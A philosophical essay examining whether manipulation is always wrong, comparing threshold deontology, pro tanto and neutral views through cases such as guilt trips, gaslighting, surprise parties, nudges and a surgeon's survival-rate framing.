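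Alexander also argues that odd things happen near the threshold T. In an example Cook discusses, T for torturing an innocent person is 100 lives. A terrorist has hidden 100 hostages with bombs, and the police start torturing his innocent mother on live television. The terrorist reveals where one hostage is. Now only 99 are at risk, so the police have to stop. In another example there are only 99 hostages, and the police lure a man in a wheelchair towards the bomb to bring the number to 100. The examples would be just as odd if the police were manipulating the mother instead of torturing her.

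Some of this oddness affects any view on which enough lives can justify a wrong. If torturing the mother is pro tanto wrong, and the wrong weighs exactly as much as 99.5 lives, the police should also stop at 99. But on a weighing view the options are almost equally bad at that point, so choosing the wrong one matters little. By contrast, if T is like the top of a dam, adding one hostage makes a duty that overrode everything else suddenly give way.

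Moore (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, replies that nothing special happens at the threshold T. The most stringent obligation always wins. Below T that is the obligation not to torture, and above T it is the obligation to save people. This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds are an arbitrary addition to deontology. But Moore accepts that he needs a non-circular account of stringency, and his reply makes his view look much more like ordinary weighing.

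One could also make T vague. Cook suggests a range, set by averaging people's considered judgements within a culture. Breaking the prohibition becomes permissible at the lower end and obligatory at the upper end. Alexander objected to this sort of answer in 2008. Even if almost everyone's intuition settled on 56 lives, he would want a deeper explanation of why that should decide the matter. The suggestion works especially badly for manipulation. In a culture where parents routinely use guilt trips, the average judgement would probably put T very low, and a daughter who complained about the guilt trips would be mistaken until she had changed enough people's minds.

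Another proposal is to let T rise with the gravity of the act instead of setting a single T for everything. In *Deontological Ethics*, Alexander and Moore give the example that it takes less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby. This seems right, but they add that a sliding T may produce the same verdicts as a form of consequentialism that gives extra weight to what the agent does.

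The threshold also depends on how harms add up. Most people wouldn't kill someone to prevent a million headaches, which suggests that small harms don't add up to justify a grave wrong. Manipulation can also involve many small wrongs. Suppose a road safety poster exaggerates a danger, tricking a million readers very slightly and saving three lives. The poster is easy to justify if we compare the lives saved with the wrong to each reader, but it may not be if we add up the million small wrongs. A threshold deontologist has to choose between these methods before a figure for T means anything.

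### Guilt trips, bluffs and gaslighting

The threshold T for a guilt trip would have to be low, since keeping a drunk friend off the road is enough to justify one, and getting your father to see a doctor about a lump probably is too. But Cook argues that a view with low thresholds hardly counts as deontology, because trivial harms could override its prohibitions. So a threshold deontologist can either set T high for guilt trips, which is implausible, or set it low and hold something very like the pro tanto view.

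Bluffs are more serious if they involve lying. Suppose a storm is coming and a stubborn hiker won't leave the mountain, so you lie and tell him the last bus leaves in ten minutes. A real risk of serious injury seems enough to justify the lie, but a risk of getting wet does not.

Sustained gaslighting is the strongest example in favor of a high T. If a man spends months making his wife doubt her own memory, sparing the family a lot of arguments does nothing to justify it. It might take saving several lives to justify what he did. Emergencies rarely allow months to act, so in practice a high T for sustained gaslighting would amount to an absolute prohibition.

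Let H be the harm that manipulating would prevent but the best honest alternative would not. On the threshold view, manipulation is permissible only if H is greater than T. On the pro tanto view, it is permissible only if the reasons for it together outweigh the wrong, W. If preventing harm were the only reason to manipulate anyone, and T were equal to W, the two views would always imply the same verdict. Spector, in *Constitutional Proportionality and Moral Deontology*, still classes "balance deontology" and "threshold deontology" as different structures, and in practice they do lead to different verdicts.

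Suppose you lure a friend to her surprise party by pretending that you need help moving a sofa. You aren't averting any harm, so H is zero, and the threshold view forbids the trick unless something defeats the prohibition. On the pro tanto view, the pleasure she'll get can outweigh the reason against manipulating her. A threshold set well above W also forbids some manipulation that would save lives. If T were five lives, the FBI interrogator would have to choose an honest method that led to one more expected death than manipulation would.

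The views can also differ about what you owe the person afterwards. If only consequences matter once H passes T, the prohibition on manipulating your drunk friend no longer applies, and you don't owe him anything. On the pro tanto view, you probably owe him an explanation in the morning.

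## Does manipulation always count against an act?

You were right to manipulate your drunk friend, but you owe him an explanation in the morning only if something counted against doing it. The pro tanto view implies that the manipulation itself did. On the neutral view, he can complain only about something else, such as a lie or, according to Gibert, the infringement of some other right.

A clear case of manipulation with nothing against it would refute the pro tanto view. The neutral view is false if some clear case of manipulation is objectionable even though the manipulator hasn't lied, broken a promise, infringed any other right or done any harm.

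### The abusive partner

The most promising counterexample to the neutral view comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which Irving manipulates Tonya into not going back to her abusive partner. He seems to do the right thing, but helping her honestly would still have been better.

The two most obvious explanations of what is wrong with manipulation are harm and loss of autonomy. Harm can't be the problem here, because Irving does Tonya good. Loss of autonomy isn't obviously the problem either, since Tonya made the decision herself and Irving is helping her keep to it. Noggle also imagines a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that leaves her with more careers to choose from and a better grasp of her own beliefs. If something still counts against what Irving and the teacher do, it must be something other than harm or loss of autonomy.

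Someone who thinks manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy could reply that Irving takes away a little of Tonya's autonomy this evening and gives her much more later. The loss is the reason against manipulating her, but the later gain outweighs it. Noggle thinks someone can reply this way, but the reply won't satisfy people who believe you shouldn't undermine someone's autonomy even to give that person more of it.

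But does the case show that anything counts against the manipulation? Suppose Tonya has agreed to see her ex tonight, and Irving has two equally effective ways to change her mind. He could read her the letter she wrote to herself on the day she left. Or he could invite her over and put on a film about a violent marriage, pretending he picked it at random but knowing it will frighten her into cancelling. Most people would tell Irving to read the letter.

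This preference might be explained by something bad about the film, or by something extra good about the letter, which reminds Tonya of her own reasons and might help her the next time she wavers. A handmade birthday card is better than a card from a shop, but that is no reason against buying a card. So the fact that honesty would have been better doesn't by itself show that anything counts against manipulation.

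Comparing Irving's planned choice of film with a chance one is more revealing. Suppose he really does pick the film at random, knowing nothing about Tonya's plans, and it frightens her into cancelling. Her fear and her decision are the same as before. She would have nothing to complain about if she found out years later that it was a coincidence, but if she found out that he had planned it, she might feel that he had handled her, even though she might also be grateful. The letter plays no part in this comparison, so the difference must come from Irving's plan.

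Someone with a neutral view will say that Irving pretended to have picked the film at random, and that this small deception is wrong for the usual reasons. If Irving instead just puts the film on and Tonya doesn't ask why, there is no pretence. Her complaint is then weaker, but it doesn't seem to disappear. It's hard to be sure how much of it remains, partly because Tonya has just left a controlling partner and so has special reasons to hate being steered.

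Even if some complaint remains, one case can't show that manipulation *always* counts against an act. Showing that would take an explanation of what is wrong with manipulation that applies to every case. Massimo Renzo and Noggle each published such an explanation in 2025.

### Renzo: turning someone's agency against itself

In *Why Manipulation Is Wrong*, which Noggle quotes in the Stanford Encyclopedia, Renzo says that to manipulate people is to interfere intentionally with their efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they fall short. They may fail to do what they have reason to do, or do it for the wrong reason. Tonya stays at home for the wrong reason if she does so because a film scared her rather than because of what her ex did to her.

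On Renzo's account, the manipulator needs the target's *practical agency*, the capacity to weigh reasons and act on them, to be working. If Irving put a sleeping pill in Tonya's tea, she would miss the meeting because he had disabled her agency. When he shows her the film, he relies on her to imagine the evening ahead, worry about it and make up her mind. Renzo calls this use of her thinking "a special form of using someone as a means".

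Manipulators like Irving, who act for the target's sake, are a problem for the Kantian argument against manipulation. Renzo replies that a kind manipulator makes the target's happiness his own end, but doesn't treat her as free to choose whether and how to pursue her ends. "I am still imposing my end on you," he writes. Tonya may want to be rid of her ex and still be entitled to decide for herself whether to see him tonight.

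The reply is weaker if Tonya has already chosen the method. Suppose that on the day she left, she told Irving, "If I start to weaken, do whatever it takes, including tricks." When he puts on the film, he is carrying out her decision about how to pursue her ends. Renzo could say that Tonya can't make that decision for her later self, or that she has waived her complaint. But if she has waived it, nothing counts against Irving's manipulation unless it is wrong for some other reason.

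A footballer who feints uses the defender's agency against itself, as every manipulator does on Renzo's account. He needs the defender to read his movements intelligently and reach the wrong conclusion, but nobody thinks he has wronged the defender. Renzo's account seems to imply that there is something wrong with every case of manipulation, so to allow for the feint he has to add that some circumstances, such as having agreed to play, remove the wrong. With that addition, his account supports the presumptive or combined view better than the pro tanto view. Renzo leaves room for such exceptions in *Manipulation and Practical Agency*, the abstract of a talk, where he asks what is wrong with manipulative behaviour "when something is wrong with it".

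Renzo's account also doesn't easily explain manipulation by pressure. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, describes a terrible cook called Mark who tells his wife Carola to eat the lunch he has made or he will hurt himself. If she eats it, she is responding well to her reasons, because Mark has given her an excellent one. Klenk uses the example against Noggle's 1996 definition, but it is as much a problem for Renzo. Either Mark doesn't manipulate Carola, which is hard to believe, or manipulation doesn't always make people respond badly to their reasons. What Mark does is plainly wrong, so the pro tanto view can still be true of him, but Renzo hasn't explained why it would be.

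In another of Klenk's examples, a politician discovers that voters care about the environment. She gives them good arguments for protecting it and wins the election, although she doesn't care about it herself. Klenk thinks she manipulates the voters. On Renzo's account she probably doesn't, because they seem to respond well to good reasons. If Klenk is right that this is manipulation, and the politician keeps her promises in office, it is hard to say what the voters could complain about except her insincerity.

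Noggle points out that it is also unclear which reasons Renzo means. Suppose Tonya sincerely but wrongly believes that her ex has changed. If her reasons depend on what she believes, she has reason to see him, and Irving's film gets in the way. If they depend on the facts, she has reason to stay at home, and the film helps her do what she should, even if not for the right reason. Whether Irving manipulates her may depend on which kind of reason Renzo means.

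### Noggle: inducing mistakes

In 1996, Noggle asked what is wrong with manipulation that doesn't deceive anyone, if deceptive manipulation is wrong because it deceives. In 2025, he answered that all manipulators induce mistakes, and that manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad. Trickery induces faulty states of mind, such as false beliefs and misplaced fears, and pressure induces *akrasia*, which is acting against one's own better judgement.

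This explains why swindling a widow is so much worse than sulking about a restaurant, since losing your savings is a much worse mistake than eating at the wrong place. It also explains why Irving should prefer the letter to the film. The film might leave Tonya thinking that this particular evening is more dangerous than it is, whereas the letter only reminds her of things that are true.

The main worry about Noggle's account, which he raises himself, is that people often experience manipulation as a violation, but they don't normally experience mistakes that way. Suppose Irving carelessly gives Tonya the wrong time for a train and she misses a party. Suppose instead that he wanted her to miss it and played on her shyness until she decided not to go. She loses the same thing in both cases, but only in the second would she feel that he had violated her. Noggle could say that it's worse to induce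 a mistake on purpose, just as it's worse to hurt someone on purpose. But then much of what is wrong lies in deliberately interfering with someone's decisions, which brings him closer to Renzo. According to Noggle, Cohen doubts that mistakes are bad in the right way to explain what is wrong with manipulation.

It also matters whose standards decide what counts as a mistake. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, explains that Noggle's 1996 definition uses the manipulator's standards. This makes manipulating like lying, which depends on what the speaker believes, not on what is true. Werner says this parallel is supposed to explain why manipulation is pro tanto wrong.

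The parallel creates a problem for the claim that manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad. Suppose you want the last mushrooms in the fridge. You think they are safe, but you hint that they aren't until your brother is too scared to eat them. In fact, they are poisonous. Your brother now believes the truth and has the right amount of fear, so he hasn't made a mistake. You still did something wrong, just as a liar does when what he says happens to be true. If this counts as manipulation, it is wrong because you tried to induce a mistake, and the badness of mistakes can explain that only indirectly.

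Using the correct standards instead of the manipulator's would avoid a different problem. Werner imagines a racist school principal who speaks condescendingly to a student from an oppressed group to make her afraid. He sincerely believes she should fear people like him, so by his own standards he isn't leading her into a mistake. On Noggle's 1996 definition, he probably isn't manipulating her, which Werner finds implausible.

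But if we use the correct standards, somebody has to say what they are. Noggle describes Sarah Skwire's complaint about *Phishing for Phools*, a book by the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller. Skwire suspected that they called various sales practices manipulative because they considered the customers' choices irrational, and she thought this showed contempt for people poorer than the two economists. Anyone who defines manipulation in terms of mistakes runs the same risk of treating other people's tastes as evidence of manipulation.

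Finally, some mistakes are hardly bad. In 1996, Noggle retold a story about students of B. F. Skinner, a psychologist famous for training animals with rewards. They supposedly conspired to pay attention only when he stepped towards the door, and soon he was lecturing from the hallway. It isn't obvious that Skinner made a mistake, since a lecturer has good reason to stand wherever students listen. At most, he was wrong about why they were listening. If that is enough to make the prank manipulative, there is only a very weak reason against it, which is still consistent with the pro tanto view.

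So Noggle's account shows that manipulation always counts against an act only if manipulators always try to get people to make mistakes and those mistakes are always at least a little bad. Pressure casts the most doubt on the first condition. Noggle claims that pressure works through akrasia, but he acknowledges that this may not convince everyone.

### Cohen's argument from missing features

Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, a paper due to appear after his 2025 book, argues that explanations like these were bound to fail. His argument goes roughly like this:

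1. If manipulation were pro tanto wrong, some wrong-making feature would be present in every case of it.
2. No wrong-making feature, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case.
3. So manipulation isn't pro tanto wrong.

The second premise seems right about deception, because a teenager who nags for a phone deceives nobody. It also seems right about exploitation, because Irving doesn't take unfair advantage of Tonya for his own benefit.

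Disrespect for autonomy is harder to rule out. In *Evaluating Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) argues that manipulation is wrong on two grounds. The Kantian ground is that it deprives people of agency, insults their dignity and fails to respect their autonomy. The welfarist ground, which concerns how well people's lives go, is that it displaces the choices of the people whose lives are at stake. The welfarist ground presumably isn't decisive when the manipulator knows better than the target, as sometimes happens. But the Kantian ground would apply to every case if manipulation always deprived people of agency.

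An example in Cohen's book casts doubt on whether manipulation always counts against an act, at least in a way that matters. A small girl refuses to change out of her pyjamas, so her parent tells her that getting dressed faster than the parent does will show she is now "truly a grown up". It's hard to see much disrespect for autonomy here, since a small child isn't entitled to spend the day in her pyjamas if the family has to leave the house.

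But this example doesn't help Cohen against Renzo or Noggle. The parent uses the girl's own reasoning to serve the parent's end, and the girl makes a mistake, because dressing quickly doesn't make anyone a grown-up. Cohen's argument works by eliminating features, so it depends on having the right list. Cohen would have to show either that these two features are missing from some other case, or that they don't make manipulation wrong.

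The first premise is also doubtful, because trickery could be wrong for one reason and pressure for another, just as different poisons do harm in different ways. It would be something of a coincidence if the two reasons together covered every case of manipulation, but Cohen can't rule this out just by showing that trickery and pressure share no wrong-making feature. He needs at least one example of manipulation with nothing wrong with it.

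### Does he need a very broad definition?

Some of the cases that Noggle attributes to Cohen in the Stanford Encyclopedia involve calming people's insecurities by non-rational means so that they can get along with others. Suppose a new colleague is terrified of her first meeting, and you make her laugh with an embarrassing story about your own. She relaxes and does well. Nothing seems wrong with this.

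If the story is true, though, telling it is innocent, but it involves no trickery or pressure, so it isn't manipulation unless the word covers much more than those. If you made the story up, you have manipulated her, but not completely innocently, because you also lied to her, and a true story would have been better.

Cohen does use the word to cover more. He thinks that when we call an influence manipulation, we are seeing it as operating a person like a mechanism. According to Noggle's summary, how far we see it that way depends on features including getting into the target's head, exploiting psychological vulnerabilities, hiding what is going on, having effects the target doesn't want, and departing from what people expect in the situation. Your true story is meant to work on your colleague's nerves, and you don't announce its purpose, so it might count as manipulation to a small degree.

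Cohen also thinks manipulation seems bad because its most extreme examples are bad. This is a good explanation if manipulation is like heat. Extreme heat burns people, but that doesn't make a warm bath slightly bad. But if manipulation is like cruelty, then mild cases are mildly bad. Hansel's sulk about the restaurant is a mild case, and it does seem mildly bad. On the other hand, luring a friend to her surprise party is clearly trickery, and most people would think there was nothing wrong with it at all.

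The surprise party is therefore a better example for Cohen than calming a nervous colleague, because it counts as manipulation even without a broad definition of the term. So do the footballer's feint and the magician's misdirection. If these cases are innocent, manipulation is not always pro tanto wrong.

They don't support the neutral view, however, because we can explain why these particular tricks are innocent. The defender agreed to play football, and the audience bought tickets. Your friend didn't agree to the party, but you are relying on her being happy about it. If she has told you she hates surprises, she can complain about the trick as well as the party, because you used her willingness to help with the sofa to get her somewhere she had asked you not to take her. This suggests that tricking her would normally have been wrong, and that her likely consent removed the wrong.

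To support the neutral view, Cohen needs cases of manipulation that are innocent without any special feature that could explain their innocence. The target must not have agreed to the manipulation, explicitly or otherwise, or done something to deserve it. Convincing cases are hard to find if manipulation is limited to trickery and pressure. There are plenty if manipulation includes telling true stories to nervous colleagues, but Noggle and Renzo never claimed that there was anything wrong with those. Cohen's warning in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* (2023) applies here: there is a serious risk that people will argue past each other when they mean different things by these words.

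### What the word conveys

Noggle objects that a neutral definition leaves out part of what people mean, since they usually call an influence manipulation partly to criticize it. This doesn't show that manipulation is always bad. When people say that something smells, they usually mean that it smells bad, because they tend to mention smells that bother them, but having a smell isn't bad in itself. Similarly, if people mostly mention manipulation when they resent it, the word would come to imply criticism even if most manipulation were harmless.

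Usage also varies among psychologists. The evolutionary psychologist David Buss uses "manipulation" more or less as a synonym for "influence" in his papers on how people affect one another's behaviour. By contrast, as Werner notes, psychologists who study narcissism and psychopathy routinely describe people with those traits as manipulative, which is not a neutral description.

Noggle offers his claim about ordinary conversation as an observation, without survey results to support it. A good survey would describe a range of influences without calling them manipulative, then ask people whether each one is manipulative and whether there is anything wrong with it. If Cohen is right, many people should say that an influence is manipulative but that there is nothing wrong with it. If people hardly ever said that, they might believe that manipulation is always wrong, or they might call an influence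 manipulative only after deciding that it is wrong. The survey alone couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

### Does usefulness show that nothing is wrong?

Cohen's second argument is meant to establish the stronger claim that manipulation isn't even bad in itself. Things can be bad without being wrong, as headaches are, so manipulation could be bad in itself even if it isn't pro tanto wrong. Cohen argues that manipulation plays a central part in a good human life. He calls it a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate, get past psychological barriers and understand each other when rational persuasion would fail or backfire. He therefore finds it implausible that manipulation is always bad to some extent.

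According to the publisher's description of his book, Cohen (2025) accepts that manipulation is often morally bad. This is consistent with his claim that it isn't even typically bad, since something can happen often without being typical. He also thinks we can't decide whether manipulation is good or bad without studying what human beings are like, a position he calls "metaethical humanism". People need manipulation, though creatures without insecurities or wounded pride might not.

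The trouble with this argument is that something can be indispensable and still be bad to some extent. Dentists can't do without drilling, but the pain it causes is still bad. The phrase "pro tanto" describes such cases. Cohen's examples may show only that manipulation does enough good to outweigh whatever is wrong with it.

The fact that manipulation is everywhere doesn't help much either. In the Stanford Encyclopedia, Noggle discusses a similar argument about "nudges", subtle ways of steering people towards better choices without coercing them. Some defenders of nudges say that it isn't manipulative to arrange a choice deliberately, because every choice has to be arranged somehow. Noggle imagines Jones, who is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he can't avoid bumping into people. Jones deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Some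 bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse this bump. Similarly, we can't avoid influencing people by means other than argument, but that doesn't mean we may use any means we like.

Cohen could reply that manipulation, unlike the pain of the dentist's drill, is part of what makes human relationships good. Everyone would prefer painless dentistry, but a friendship without any tact or charm would be a worse friendship. This reply would be strong if it were true of manipulation in particular. We can test that by asking, for each example, whether we would prefer an honest alternative that worked just as well.

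In one of Cohen's everyday examples, your daughter won't get dressed, which makes you late to meet an easily offended colleague. You text the colleague and make the delay sound a bit more dramatic than it was, so that she won't feel disrespected. If you knew that the plain truth would satisfy her just as well, you would have no reason to exaggerate, and it would seem better not to. So something did count against exaggerating, though very little, and sparing her feelings outweighed it. That something may only be that exaggerating is a sort of lie, which someone who thinks manipulation is morally neutral can accept.

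The case of the nervous colleague at the meeting is different, because arguing that she has no grounds for being nervous would make things worse. Cohen is right that rational persuasion is sometimes useless. But sincere warmth and true stories are also honest alternatives to manipulation. If these can do most of what's needed to ease social interactions, then most of the good that Cohen credits to manipulation comes from other things, and he hasn't shown that relationships would be worse without trickery and pressure.

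Some friction may remain that only trickery or pressure can remove. If so, the pro tanto view has an uncomfortable implication. Cohen asks at the start of his book whether it is a human tragedy if society can't run smoothly without manipulation. Someone with the pro tanto view seems to have to say that it is, at least a small one, and that even the kindest people do things every day that they have some reason to regret.

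This is less strange than it sounds if the reasons are small enough. Making a cup of tea uses electricity, which is a reason not to make it, but a very weak one. The pro tanto view can treat the exaggerated text message in the same way. But the comparison also shows why it's hard to prove that manipulation *always* counts against an act. We know that making tea uses electricity because we can measure it. With the kindest and most trivial tricks, our only evidence is a sense that honesty would have been slightly better, and in cases like the surprise party most people have no such sense.

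## What can outweigh the wrong

Even Cohen accepts that manipulation is often bad, so almost everyone in this dispute needs to explain what can justify it. People who admit to manipulating someone usually say that they were protecting somebody else, that it was for the target's own good, that they were helping her stick to her own decision, that the manipulation was minor, or that nothing honest would have worked. The last two aren't really reasons to manipulate anyone, though they can affect whether manipulation is permissible.

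### Five common justifications

Protecting other people is the most convincing justification for manipulation. It outweighs the wrong but doesn't remove it. The danger to cyclists justifies guilt-tripping your drunk friend out of driving, but it would still be better to persuade him honestly if you could.

This justification is much weaker if the target is entitled to refuse what the manipulator wants. Suppose a man needs a kidney, and his mother guilt-trips his sister into giving him one of hers. Like you, the mother may have saved a life. But her guilt trip is much harder to defend than yours, because the sister is entitled to keep her kidney and your friend isn't entitled to drive drunk. Your friend may also have forfeited some of his right to complain, but the mother's guilt trip is harder to defend even if he honestly thinks he's sober.

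Benefit to the target can also outweigh the wrong without cancelling it, but not if she would reject the end the manipulation serves. A patient who would rather have two good years at home than five in and out of hospital gains nothing she wants from being tricked into the five. Even when the manipulator and the target want the same thing, he may be wrong about how to get it. Sunstein points out that people are likely to know things about their own lives that outsiders don't, so an outsider who replaces their choice with his own will often choose worse.

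Blumenthal-Barby (2012), in *Between Reason and Coercion*, gives an example where the benefit is harder to reject. A competent patient hesitates to take a psychiatric drug. His doctor knows that without it he will lose the ability to make important medical decisions, so she sandwiches the risks between descriptions of the benefits, a tactic he probably wouldn't accept if he knew about it. Blumenthal-Barby thinks this could be justified even if autonomy is all that matters, because it protects his ability to make decisions later. That ability is useful to him whatever else he wants. However, the doctor could also have been honest and told him that he was about to lose it, which is an excellent reason to take the drug.

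Manipulation can protect a choice its target has already settled on, as when Irving manipulates Tonya to keep her from going back to the abusive partner she has decided to leave. Protecting her choice normally outweighs the wrong rather than defeating it, because deciding to leave someone isn't the same as agreeing to be tricked into staying away. If she has told Irving to use tricks, her permission may defeat the wrong.

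The justification fails if Tonya has changed her mind and not just lost her resolve. It can be hard to tell which has happened, and a manipulator who disagrees with her new decision will be tempted to call it a relapse. One sign is whether she still accepts her original reasons for leaving. If she says, "I know he'll hit me again, but I can't stand being alone," Irving has some grounds for thinking her earlier choice is still her own. If she thinks she was mistaken about what happened, he should argue with her about that.

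Triviality, by contrast, gives no reason to act. It only makes the wrong small enough for an ordinary reason to outweigh. In another of Blumenthal-Barby's examples, a wife who knows that her husband loves tools buys a new lawn mower to get him to mow the lawn. If this is wrong at all, a tidy lawn is enough to outweigh the wrong. Blumenthal-Barby suggests that we don't object because we expect our partners to influence us in such ways. If she's right, the expectation defeats the wrong, and would do so even in a less trivial case. Triviality stops justifying manipulation when small cases add up, as they would if the wife handled her husband like this over every decision they made.

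Finally, the lack of an honest alternative never justifies manipulation by itself. If a salesman has no honest way to sell a worthless warranty, that's a reason not to sell it. The lack of an alternative matters only because other reasons for manipulating someone can't outweigh the wrong if honesty would serve them equally well. People often claim they have no alternative when the honest method is just slower or more embarrassing.

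Some people have few alternatives to manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Len Bowers, a professor of psychiatric nursing, who suggests that prisoners' manipulation may be a "low-key way of fighting back" at a system that has taken away their freedom. A prisoner whose written requests go unanswered has a better excuse for flattering a guard than the governor has for flattering the prisoner, because the governor could change the rules.

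### What makes the wrong heavier

A more manipulative act isn't always more wrong. Luring a friend to a surprise party takes weeks of planning and several false stories, but it's hardly wrong. A surgeon who mentions one number but not another does something much less elaborate that may be much worse.

The importance of the choice explains most of this difference. But importance can count for manipulation as well as against it, because a well-meaning manipulator can do more good when the choice matters more. If someone's life is at stake, that is a reason to steer her towards the right choice and also a reason to let her make it herself.

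The strength of the influence matters too. Faden, Beauchamp and King judged whether manipulation threatens autonomy partly by how hard the target finds it to resist. Blumenthal-Barby objects that this overlooks hidden influences, since nobody can resist what they haven't noticed. So even a weak influence can threaten autonomy if it is hidden. *SHAPE* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn, 2023), a framework for judging influence designed with algorithms in mind, distinguishes secrecy about the intention from secrecy about the means. For example, you might know that a social media company wants as much of your time as possible without knowing how its software gets it.

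*Manipulation in politics and public policy* proposes a "hypothetical disclosure test" to measure how manipulative an influence is. In a simple version, we imagine the manipulator explaining what he's doing while he does it. Janice's father could say, "I'm telling you how worried we are so that you'll cancel your holiday," and it might still work. Iago's plan would fail if he told Othello what he was doing. But a surprise party does as badly on this test as Iago's plan, so the test can't measure how wrong an act is. Concealment seems bad mainly because it stops people from protecting themselves, and the guest of honour has nothing to protect herself from.

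Repetition makes manipulation worse because it adds more wrongs and can make the target easier to manipulate the next time. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues mention evidence that people are more likely to believe a statement they have heard many times. Gaslighting goes further, because someone who has learned to distrust her own memory can no longer rely on it to notice the gaslighting.

This is also why it's worse to manipulate someone vulnerable. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that less sophisticated people are easier to trick, while people desperate for money or company are easier to pressure. A lonely man whose only friend threatens to stop visiting stands to lose much more than a popular man would if a friend made the same threat.

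Lastly, it matters whether the target can undo the result. You can cancel a magazine subscription that someone tricked you into buying, but the sister can't get her kidney back. If the result is reversible, the manipulator can also own up while the target still has time to undo it.

### Judging nudges

Blumenthal-Barby thinks bioethicists have relied too much on sorting influences into persuasion, manipulation and coercion, as if the label could settle what is allowed. She replaces "manipulation" with "nonargumentative influence", which either bypasses people's reasoning, as framing and default options do, or counters it, as social pressure and appeals to emotion often do. To judge a particular influence, she asks six questions:

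- Does it significantly block or burden any options?
- Does the person know that someone is intentionally influencing her, and how?
- What is her attitude to being influenced in this way, or what would it be if she knew?
- What could she reasonably expect from someone in this relationship?
- What obligations does the influencer have in the relationship, such as a duty to promote her autonomy?
- Would the influence damage the relationship, for instance by implying a lack of respect?

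On Blumenthal-Barby's view, a threat to autonomy is a reason against an influence, but not always a decisive one. Her questions are good for finding what is wrong with an influence, but they don't settle how much weight each answer has. She deliberately leaves out whether the influencer's goal is good, because people argue about these influences even when it is.

The last question can also give odd results. Blumenthal-Barby imagines two doctors who show a patient the same frightening video of what could happen without surgery. One thinks it will help the patient understand the danger, while the other thinks the patient is too stupid and emotional to follow an argument. The patient senses this, and Blumenthal-Barby says the second case is wrong because it damages the relationship. But if the second doctor hid his contempt perfectly, the relationship would survive even though he was still treating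 the patient with contempt.

Other writers say more about what could justify a manipulative influence. Wilkinson, in *Can Manipulative Health Campaigns Be Justified?*, discusses a Californian advertisement in which three glamorous men light cigarettes that immediately wilt, and a beautiful woman walks away from each man. A voiceover says that smoking is a leading cause of impotence. Wilkinson thinks the advertisement arguably exaggerates the risk and plays on men's fears, but points out that tobacco companies had spent years presenting smoking as manly. If the advertisement makes smokers suspicious of both sides, they are less manipulated than before, and it does not damage their autonomy.

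Wilkinson argues that if an anti-smoking campaign merely replaces the tobacco companies' manipulation with its own, smokers are no less autonomous than before, and the health benefit decides in the campaign's favour. This works only if there was no way to free smokers from manipulation, the campaign's methods are no worse than the tobacco companies', and the smokers wouldn't soon have seen through the marketing themselves. Wilkinson also admits being drawn to the view that the campaign still fails to respect people, in which case its benefits would have to outweigh that failure. So the argument covers both defeat and outweighing, depending on what the advertisement does to people. It doesn't cover a breast screening campaign that uses maternal guilt, because no industry is manipulating women into avoiding screening.

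Nys and Engelen (2017), in *Judging Nudging*, argue that manipulative nudges can be justified when they preserve people's autonomy, which is close to Irving's excuse. They also think that a nudge that violates some people's autonomy can be legitimate if it results from a genuinely democratic process. Blumenthal-Barby makes a similar concession about graphic warnings on cigarette packets. Some smokers would reject being influenced like this, so she suggests asking whether the majority would endorse it. A vote may permit the government to go ahead, but an outvoted smoker still seems to have a complaint. Democratic approval therefore seems to help outweigh the wrong, whereas each person's own consent could defeat it.

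All these arguments need a condition that comes from Sunstein's point about who knows best. He has argued elsewhere that manipulative nudges are sometimes justified, but a nudge is most defensible when the outsider knows more than the chooser about the particular choice. Smokers, for example, may underestimate the harm cigarettes do to them, but they are unlikely to be wrong about whether they enjoy smoking.

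### The surgeon who says "90% survive"

Suppose a surgeon believes that her patient should have an operation that 90% of people survive. She knows that patients agree more readily if she says "90% survive" than if she says "10% die", so she tells him only the survival rate.

The classic evidence that this works comes from McNeil and colleagues (1982), *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*. They asked 238 patients with other conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 doctors to imagine having lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some read that, of 100 people having surgery, 90 would survive the treatment, 68 would be alive after a year and 34 after five years. For radiation the figures were 100, 77 and 22. Others read the same results as numbers of deaths. Overall, 75% of those who read about survival chose surgery, compared with 58% of those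 who read about deaths. The effect appeared in all three groups, including the doctors.

Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, repeated the experiment with 150 Italian students and found a much larger gap, with 81.3% choosing surgery in the survival version and 20.0% in the mortality version. But many students had misread the death figures. The text said that of 100 surgical patients, 10 would die during treatment, 32 would have died by one year and 66 by five years. Some students added these figures and got 108 deaths. In a second experiment, Macchi and Zulato made it clear that each later figure meant additional deaths, and the gap almost vanished, with 73.3% choosing surgery in the survival version and 71.1% in the mortality version.

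This doesn't explain why a single figure such as "90% survive" would sway anyone, since there is nothing to add up. Yeo, in *Framing effects from misleading implicatures*, relies on experiments by the psychologist David Mandel in which 64% of people read a statement like "400 die" as meaning *at least* 400. If patients read "90 survive" in the same way, they think the operation may be safer than it is. When Mandel added the word "exactly", the framing effect disappeared. Other researchers have failed to replicate this, but Yeo argues that a reasonable suspicion is enough, because a doctor can avoid the problem with only a word or two.

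In *Should patients listen to how doctors frame messages?*, Gigerenzer (2014) defends patients who respond to the frame. A patient needs to know how likely he is to survive without the operation, but he can't learn this from the operation's survival or mortality rate, so he takes the surgeon's choice of words as a hint. The hint is often accurate. In experiments with hypothetical scenarios, 80 to 94% of people described a treatment by its survival rate when the alternative was worse.

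If that is all that happens, the surgeon probably isn't manipulating the patient. She thinks he should have the operation, and he correctly infers this. But if she is counting on him to think the operation is safer than it is, or not to think about dying, she is using trickery. Even an accurate hint is worse than an open recommendation, because he can ask her to defend a recommendation.

Some defenders of nudges would reply that the surgeon has to describe the risk somehow, and even if she gives both figures, she has to put one first. But as with Jones in Noggle's crowded subway car, the fact that she can't avoid influencing her patient doesn't entitle her to choose her words for the sake of that influence. The analogy shows that she can't excuse her choice by saying that some influence was unavoidable. It doesn't show that her choice was wrong, since Jones meant to hurt his rival and she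 means to help.

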